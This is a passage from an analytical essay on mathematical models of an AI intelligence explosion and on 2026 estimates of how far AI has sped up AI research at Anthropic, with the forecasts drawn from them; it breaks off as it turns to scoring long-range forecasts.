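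In Jones's model the researchers are human, and a better technology does not directly produce more of them. Automation changes this. If AI systems do the research, the amount of labour is the computing power that runs them, C, multiplied by how efficiently they use it. Let A stand for that efficiency. Then L = C × A, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power held constant, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore hyperbolic exactly when λ is greater than β, which happens when the extra AI labour more than makes up for the harder problems. If λ is 0.5, the outer columns of the table differ only in whether β is 0.6 or 0.4.

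The meaning of A has changed. It now measures efficiency, so the number of AI researchers multiplies but the intelligence of each one does not. Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a more accurate name. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more effective. But this still leaves us without a model of an actual intelligence explosion.

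### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists usually estimate the ratio λ/β. It crosses 1 at the same point as the exponent, but the two can differ elsewhere. For example, a ratio of 0.83 is compatible with an exponent of 0.9 (λ = 0.5, β = 0.6) or 0.8 (λ = 1, β = 1.2). Many papers write r for the ratio, so readers have to check what r stands for in each paper.

The ratio determines how much research effort must increase to keep efficiency growing at a steady percentage rate. At a ratio of 0.83, after each doubling of efficiency, the next doubling needs about 2.3 times the effort to happen as quickly. When research is automated, doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which supplies only twice the effort, so growth slows. At a ratio of 1.2, the next doubling needs only about 1.8 times the effort, so growth speeds up.

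The best data come from chess. For *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the research group Epoch AI studied the open-source engine Stockfish, whose developers test every proposed change and estimate how many Elo points it adds. Epoch AI converted those points into the extra computing time that would have given the same improvement, and used the number of tests as its measure of research effort. The estimated ratio was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is below the threshold of 1 but not by enough to rule out a value above it.

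Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and SAT solvers, which are programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. For each field it had only one average rate of improvement to compare with the number of people publishing on the subject, so it started from broad prior assumptions and updated them on that single data point. The median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, though not significantly. Two of the four are also awkward fits for the model, because the derivation calls for the efficiency of running AI researchers, while the vision figure measures training efficiency and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a system needs.

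Returns to research effort seem to be much lower in general than in software. For the whole US economy, Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimated a ratio of about 0.32, and Epoch AI's replication gave about 0.25. At 0.25, research effort would have to grow sixteenfold with each doubling of productivity for the next doubling to come as quickly. Software is clearly a better candidate for an explosion than the average industry, which is a poor one.

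Data on language models have not settled the question. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and the ranges fall on both sides of 1. According to the essay, an explosion is plausible if the estimates are taken at face value, but the measures of both research effort and results have serious problems. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50%, which looks reasonable on this evidence. Anyone claiming 95% in either direction would need other grounds for that confidence.

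### Growth in rounds

The form A^r is a convenience that economists adopted because it covers many cases with one number. Ord asks what happens with other forms. Let progress be any positive function of capability, dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time needed to climb all the way from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of these:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

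When A grows at rate f(A), the time it takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(A) from A's starting value to infinity. If this integral is finite, the model has a singularity at a finite time t*. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral equals 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If f(A) = A, the integral is infinite, so A grows exponentially but remains finite at every time.

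Growth can also fall between these two cases, outpacing every exponential without reaching a singularity. The simplest example is f(A) = A log A. Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it remains finite at all times. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned from one another, so that each became slightly more productive in proportion to the logarithm of the total. Ray Kurzweil preferred this form, finding it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

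AI improves in rounds, because somebody, or some system, has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. A log A would be a narrow special case only if AI improved continuously. In the A² model, if each round lasts a year and A grows by A² at the end of it, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. It stays finite because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity. The continuous version is infinite after a single year, when the version in rounds has reached 2.

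A singularity therefore requires the rounds to get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time" and proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the lengths of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up without limit. The second condition is surprisingly easy to meet, since adding one unit per round is enough. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI researchers run on the chips they are improving, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the rest take one year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

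Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If every round takes three months and the gains keep growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero, but there is no singularity, because the gains compound only four times a year. In the r = 1.1 example, A is doubling about every ten days by the end of the fourteenth year. A loop that depends on training runs of several months could not compound that often.

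Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could shrink to nothing. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and check its work) in seconds, but the gains would soon run out without a better model. Better pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while automation shortens the rounds, become a much faster exponential once they reach their minimum length, and level off later. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which outsiders currently have to guess.

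His results also limit what anyone could conclude from watching an explosion begin. Suppose capability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the economic models, this would count as hyperbolic growth. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never become infinite. A singularity depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has reached yet, so measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or exclude one without an assumption about the curve's form.

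### Where the model stops applying

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the growth of the world's population, and the curve went to infinity in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. The curve fit past data well because, for a long time, larger populations had grown faster. The percentage growth rate then peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half as people chose to have fewer children, a change the equation did not account for.

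Ord doubts that anyone modelling recursive self-improvement expects a real quantity to become infinite. Physicists often take a singularity in a model as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that point. Ord proposes reading models of self-improvement the same way, which means they must stop being accurate before the date of the singularity. A hyperbola could still describe a few years of AI progress very well, and those would be the years that mattered if capability grew by several factors of ten during them.

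An intelligence explosion could stop at a limit on intelligence itself or at something much more ordinary. Silicon chips have limits well below those of physics in general. Neural networks may fall far short of the best possible use of the same computing power, and some skills may need training data that nobody can collect in time. Ord warns against assuming that the resulting AI would be perfectly rational, let alone omniscient.

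A quantity can become infinite without anything strange happening. Suppose A is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at some kind of task, A becomes infinite, even though its share of correct answers has only risen from just under 100% to 100%. Ord points out that a widely used measure from the research organisation METR, the length of task an AI system can complete, behaves rather like this. An infinite result would mean the system was perfectly reliable at one kind of computer work, for jobs of any length, but it might still learn slowly and have no original ideas.

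### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers argued for superintelligence in words, but his argument depends on an assumption about feedback. His three premises need very different amounts of defence.

Chalmers offered two arguments for the premise that there will be human-level AI. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it, and a good enough emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, ought to be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. This premise was the controversial one for much of AI's history, but it is now the easiest to accept.

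The step from human-level AI to AI smarter than any human depends on how people build the human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if it is easy to improve and improving it yields more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible because, as he notes, better sex would not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Developers built today's leading systems with machine learning, so the premise that human-level AI will come from an extendible method has held up well.

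Chalmers argues for the step to superintelligence by repeating Good's argument at every generation. This step depends on the proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. The thesis only has to hold long enough to reach superintelligence, which takes 49 generations if superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last.

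Equal percentage gains in rounds of equal length produce exponential growth, so the proportionality thesis by itself corresponds to r = 1. At three months a round, 49 generations take about twelve years, which is fast by historical standards but hardly an explosion in the sense of the steeper models. Chalmers gets faster growth by adding that the later systems would run on much faster hardware. He also concedes that the argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If it works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm.

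He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself. He answered that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. Alan Turing, for example, helped to design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Even if returns did diminish, he added, a modest gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together produce some of the effects of an explosion. He expected that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be a decision by people or AI systems not to proceed. When he raised this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government wouldn't prevent such research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

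### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) presents the most developed philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. He grants that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may come close to the human level. But he rejects the growth assumption, which is that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than people's.

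He finds the Turing example unconvincing because it is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were all still available, and the thesis needs support across a long series of improvements. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Ord's mathematics supports the first objection, since no single stretch of a curve can establish how the rest of it behaves.

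Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* models the rate of AI improvement as the design effort going into AI divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Bostrom supposes that effort rises in proportion to a system's intelligence and that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it, which makes r equal to 2 in the notation above. He justified the second assumption by supposing that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Economists estimate that keeping up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research. This seems to me a decisive objection to Bostrom's figure, but it doesn't rule out other values of r above 1.

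Thorstad uses the same eighteenfold increase to show that ideas get harder to find. He adds that drug companies went from more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. He insists that the difficulty lies in the problems, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it. That is right, and the equation already contains it as β. The question is whether β is larger than λ, and here the chip example works against him. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times over the period, while eighteen times the effort is only about four doublings. The implied ratio is around 5. If the research workforce had doubled every time chips did, it would have outrun the growing difficulty with ease. (Chip research also needs factories and capital, which AI labour does not supply.)

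Diminishing returns of this kind would not stop progress even if β were larger. In the r = 0.9 column, A still grows 190-fold in ten years. By contrast, Chalmers's series, in which each gain is half the previous one, levels off permanently. Ord notes that the standard models cannot produce such a halt from diminishing returns alone, which he attributes to the simple form of the equation. A critic who expects progress to stall therefore needs a different form of equation, not just a lower r.

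Bottlenecks are a harder problem for the model. If nine-tenths of a process can go as fast as you like and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. The equation doesn't allow for this, because r stays the same as A grows. In AI research, the obvious bottleneck is the computing power needed to run experiments. Epoch AI gives this as a reason for caution about its own estimates, since hardware and software have historically improved together.

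How much limited computing power would slow AI research depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. Suppose that labour and computing power start out equally important and that computing power then stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, a hundred times as much AI labour makes research about thirty times faster. With an elasticity of 0.5, it makes research slightly less than twice as fast, and no amount of labour could fully double the speed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that an explosion needs an elasticity above 1 as well as self-improvement that outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Its baseline estimate is above 1, which supports the possibility of an explosion, but past data come from a period when researchers and computing power grew together. If the experiments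 that matter have to be as large as the largest training runs, clever planning will not replace many of them.

Even with a hard bottleneck, AI progress might still speed up a great deal. Ord observes that if automation made AI research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress and many of the same dangers as an explosion.

The equation also omits physical limits, and Thorstad is right that growth must end somewhere. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence. Modellers can add a term that is tiny at first and eventually stops growth, but they have to choose the level where it stops, and that choice largely determines how big the explosion is.

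Thorstad's remaining argument about growth is that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. Transistor counts on leading chips went up 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power brought only steady gains in Elo points. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. As Ord points out, progress that is linear in Elo points is therefore exponential in odds, and nobody has shown which is the natural measure of intelligence. The labour model partly avoids the issue, because twice the computing power can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them gets smarter.

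No equation can settle who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad holds that sustained acceleration over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, improbable at the outset, and that its defenders have not produced evidence to match. The force of this objection depends on what they are defending. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that such an explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Three years of progress in one would be alarming to live through, but it doesn't require anything like endless growth, and Thorstad himself says that weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration. His demand for evidence is fair for the stronger claim of sustained acceleration, and Ord's results make it very hard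 to meet, since a few years of measurements would be consistent with both an explosion and a plateau.

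## From a measured speed-up in 2026 to a date for superintelligence

Very different growth curves can fit a single year of data. Even so, in November 2026 a new estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models led several forecasters to expect automated AI research in 2027.

The research organisation METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. The researcher Ajeya Cotra then calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extended the trends to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would exist. This means roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The estimate covers only what AI can do, so working out what it means for the rest of society also requires predicting how people will use AI.

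### How much faster Anthropic was improving its models

METR tests AI models for companies, which give it free use of the models but no payment. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind the assessment. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The team worked from records and did not try the unreleased models.

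The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

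When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic may also have had a slow spell before late 2025. If its normal pace was a quarter higher than the measured one, for example, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

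The unreleased models help answer a different question, whether the faster pace has lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that there was a single jump, at the model called Mythos, with no change in the trend around it. The newer internal models make that conclusion much harder to defend. But even a lasting doubling of the pace would not be an intelligence explosion, in which the pace would keep rising.

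METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. This was a judgement based on this measurement and other evidence, and most of the team agreed with it. METR said that 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised it, and limited the claim to "well-specified tasks", where a grader can tell whether the answer is right.

METR's estimate of AI's share in the acceleration is more tentative still. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

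Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, the company's stated aim was to withhold secrets that might help its competitors speed up. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to take the 80% largely on trust. One reason to trust METR is that, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected much acceleration, so it was not confirming what it already believed. Anthropic's private estimate in August had also been just under a factor of two, but this is weak corroboration because the company and METR were using much of the same data.

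The most specific challenge to the 80% came on 28 November. Tadepalli (2026) argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR's explanation omits the computing power researchers use for experiments, which is separate from what trains the final model. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for those tests. Tadepalli calculates that this extra computing power would bring AI's share below 50%. His calculation depends on how much Anthropic actually increased its experimental computing power, which he infers from the company's incentives.

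A factor of two also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In August the company said publicly that there was a speed-up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. She may be right, but an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 cannot establish it. METR also compared the recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, which may not have been the fastest earlier period. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

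### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers considerably more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more in three steps. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. AI progress comes from more training compute and from better software, which gets more out of the same compute. Training compute did not start growing faster, so software must account for all of the extra speed. For overall progress to double, Cotra estimates that software progress had to become 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 times, because both the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.
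2. Software progress in turn needs researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model, where progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If only labour increases, it has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the same pace. After several months at the higher speed, Cotra puts the labour now needed at about 10 times.

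The first step depends on how much of normal progress came from software. If that share is s and overall progress becomes g times as fast, software progress must become 1 + (g − 1)/s times as fast. With g = 2, a share of one half gives 3 and a share of two-thirds gives 2.5, which matches Cotra's range. The table applies this formula to other speed-ups within METR's uncertainty, then squares the result as in her second step.

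| Overall speed-up due to AI | Required speed-up in software progress | Required increase in labour, before the third step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2 to 3 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.05 to 2.4 times | 4 to 6 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

The squaring turns moderate uncertainty about progress into very large uncertainty about labour. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain and says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

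Her second step also assumes that computing power for experiments kept to its old trend, an assumption Tadepalli disputes. He uses a model much like hers, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. In that model, doubling software progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times the labour. If the company also doubles its experimental compute, it needs only twice the labour.

Cotra compares the tenfold speed-up to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, doing everything ten times faster, including reading and thinking. Turning each researcher into a team of ten would not have the same effect, because ten people get in one another's way, and perhaps no amount of hiring could have matched it.

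Cotra notes that her result agrees surprisingly well with reports from Anthropic's staff, who said that the best internal model made them on average about 12 times faster at their own work in October. But that figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's earlier use of a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and its own past research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. So the agreement between 10 and 12 adds little support to the calculation.

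Other evidence points to a smaller gain, although most of it is older. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. The Slack polls asked only about speed, so they may overstate the gain in value. Anthropic reported that its engineers were contributing 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI tools began writing much of it, and added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modelled how eight times as much code would affect research as a whole if each line were as good as before. In all his models a researcher's output more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree with him.

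In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined Anthropic's suggestion that its model had made employees four times as productive, and judged even this gain very unlikely. In the rest of the title, the author promises to "radically shorten" their timelines if the claim turns out to be true.

A randomised trial would normally settle such a disagreement, but AI has made trials harder to run. METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers take 20% longer. Its second trial used more programmers and newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust its results. Many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do any of the work without AI. Those who gain most from the tools were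 probably the most likely to decline, so the trial would understate the gain. The researchers also could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

### From labour to a date

If labour is already up tenfold and better models raise it further, progress should speed up again. Cotra writes that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project tried to extrapolate less naively. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a story published in 2025 about an intelligence explosion in 2027. By late 2025, the group no longer treated that scenario as its central expectation.

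In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues first estimate the speed-up caused by AI alone, at 1.7 times the normal pace. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's measurement and adding it to the normal pace of 1 gives the same figure. The same calculation gives about 1.3 with the 1.4 for all developers, and about 1.45 if AI's share of METR's 0.9 is 50%.

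They then predicted the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Predicted arrival | Allows for further speed-up from automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to work on, in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend staff's own reports of their productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 | No |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI has automated | Late 2027 | No |
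| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Only as part of the trend |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can produce an explosion | Some time in 2027 | Yes |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 | Yes |

The six methods give dates within about eighteen months of one another, but they share much of their evidence. Several use METR's estimate or the trend behind it, two use what staff say about their own productivity, and nearly all the data come from Anthropic. If the company's progress since October 2025 is a poor guide to its progress in 2027, most of the predictions will be wrong.

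The last row comes from the AI Futures Project's model, which has many uncertain inputs, such as how much computing power matters for experiments. The group runs the model many times with different values for these inputs, producing a different history of AI progress each time. To take account of METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median remaining run, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because the runs that meet both conditions usually grow more slowly.

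They also admit that very few runs had predicted what METR found. The group had last updated its forecasts in August, less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive version of those forecasts, with inputs chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November.

Events with a 4% chance do happen, about one time in 25. But a surprise of that size should still weaken confidence in the model, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose you had been 90% sure that the model was sound, and gave the other 10% to some rival account on which a speed-up this large had a 30% chance. The model's share is then 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, and the rival's is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. After the observation, the rival has a probability of about 45%, up from 10%. (The 90% and the 30% are invented, and a different rival would give a different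 result.)

The surprise could also mean that the measurement is wrong. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and the lower end of METR's own range is 1.3. Someone who trusted the model in August has reason to suspect that the true figure is below 1.7, and should probably trust both the model and the measurement somewhat less.

Filtering the runs does neither of these things fully. It treats the 1.7 as correct and the structure of the model as sound, and looks for the fault in the inputs. The runs that pass are the unusual ones from the fast end of the range, and they produce the earliest date in the table. Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the inputs and the structure, but could not establish where the model had gone wrong. Until they can, the February date deserves less weight than the extrapolations from staff reports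 and from Anthropic's automation figures, which do not come from a model that has just failed a three-month test. (The research taste extrapolation is a simplified version of that model, so it shares some of the doubt.)

That test also covered a strikingly short period. Anthropic had already estimated its speed-up at just under two in a private document in August, so the model was probably wrong about the present as well as the future. Long-range AI forecasts start from an estimate of the current state of AI, which people outside the companies may get badly wrong.

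The group's final forecasts combine these results with the members' own judgement. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, gave it only a 50% chance before 2029. The members also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Such a slowdown is possible. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, and the AI Futures Project itself wants a pause.

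### Those who changed their minds less

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's headline combines these two conclusions, which Davidson separates.

Davidson considers each part of the feedback loop in turn. Better models have recently added a great deal of research labour, much more than he expected. That labour has sped up progress without being held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the strictest view of bottlenecks, that extra labour alone barely helps. But a shortage could still slow progress later, which Davidson always found more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only in very large training runs. He changed his mind only slightly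 about the last part of the loop, from research effort back to better models. He concludes that it "still could go either way".

Tadepalli's objection weakens one part of this. If Anthropic greatly increased its computing power for experiments, then its progress does not show that labour can speed up progress without more compute, and the strict view of bottlenecks could still be right. It would also mean that AI contributed less to the speed-up and that the evidence for an explosion is weaker. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how much compute it used for experiments each quarter, though this is probably one of the figures it least wants competitors to see.

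Davidson's distinction also limits the claim about superintelligence within a year. His simple model gives roughly that result, but only assuming that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. In 2025, he and his colleagues gave that assumption about even odds.

Mowshowitz moved his dates only slightly after the report, for the opposite reason. He already expected something like this because people at the companies had been saying so publicly for months, and he thinks those who were surprised should have listened to them. How far people updated in November therefore depended as much on what they believed in October as on the strength of the evidence.

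METR's next assessment did not easily resolve the disagreement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on the public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the second half of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Anthropic's benchmarks have the same problem, since its models now score near the maximum on more and more of them. A test that nearly every new model passes cannot show whether progress is still speeding up, so the evidence could become less clear just as the forecasts for 2027 come due.

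### From capability to social change

A superhuman AI researcher would change the work of a few companies first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that wider change will be slow. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building useful products, adopting those products, and, more slowly, adapting organisations and laws to them. They argue that fast invention does little to speed up the later stages. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

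Their main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners who replaced a central steam engine with a large electric one gained little. The big productivity gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave machines their own motors, rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work, and trained people to run it. A better motor would not have shortened that process much.

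Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. They argue that benchmarks in general have a similar problem. Passing the bar exam, for example, doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job. METR's estimate has the same limitation, because it covers tasks with clear answers.

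The most direct reply is that people are adopting AI much faster than they adopted electricity. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Revenue is a better measure than the number of users, since customers are unlikely to keep paying for something that is no use to them.

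Todd explains how those figures, which seem to show adoption accelerating, could arise without any acceleration. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate rises towards tenfold even if neither company speeds up. Suppose OpenAI starts with revenue of 10 and Anthropic with 1, and they grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Even without acceleration, this is very fast growth for a technology that is supposed to spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that buying a tool is quick but is only the first step in adopting it, as it was for factory owners who bought electric motors in 1900.

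The argument from slow adoption also applies only weakly inside the AI companies. Their staff understand the tools, can use a new model before anyone else, and need no regulator's approval to let it write code. Anthropic can speed up its research even if the average hospital changes nothing. Outside customers matter to this loop mainly because they pay for the computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason not to assume that most office workers will lose their jobs in 2028, but it gives little reason to doubt that there could be a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

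Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign factories, AI might also speed up its own adoption. AI that could do all white-collar work could rewrite a company's procedures, connect its old software and train its staff. This would remove only some of the delay. For example, a court can't decide who is liable for an AI system's mistake until a case comes before it.

Slow adoption may not be reassuring either, because the legislatures and courts that oversee AI companies are also slow to adopt AI. Davidson expects automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without an intelligence explosion, and he doubts society could cope with that.

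## How earlier long-range forecasts turned out

Forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 will soon find out whether they were right, but nobody can check a claim about 2060 yet. Many older forecasts about distant decades can be checked now because their dates have passed.

### Calibration and accuracy

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Accuracy is how close their probabilities come to what happens, and the usual measure is the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

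Suppose three people forecast which of ten countries will hold an early election next year, and two countries do. Anna gives every country a 20% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish between the countries, and her Brier score is 0.16 (lower is better). Ben gives 70% to the two countries that hold elections and 10% to the other eight. His calibration is a little worse, because everything he called 70% likely happened, but his score of 0.026 is far better. Carla is certain that no country will hold one, and scores 0.20. Counting only the answers on the right side of 50% would give Anna and Carla eight out of ten each, and most published scores for futurists are simple counts of this kind.

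### Twenty-five years of world politics

In his 2015 book *Superforecasting*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and occasional lucky guesses. At the time, he was still waiting on 25-year forecasts from his earlier research. The last of these came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

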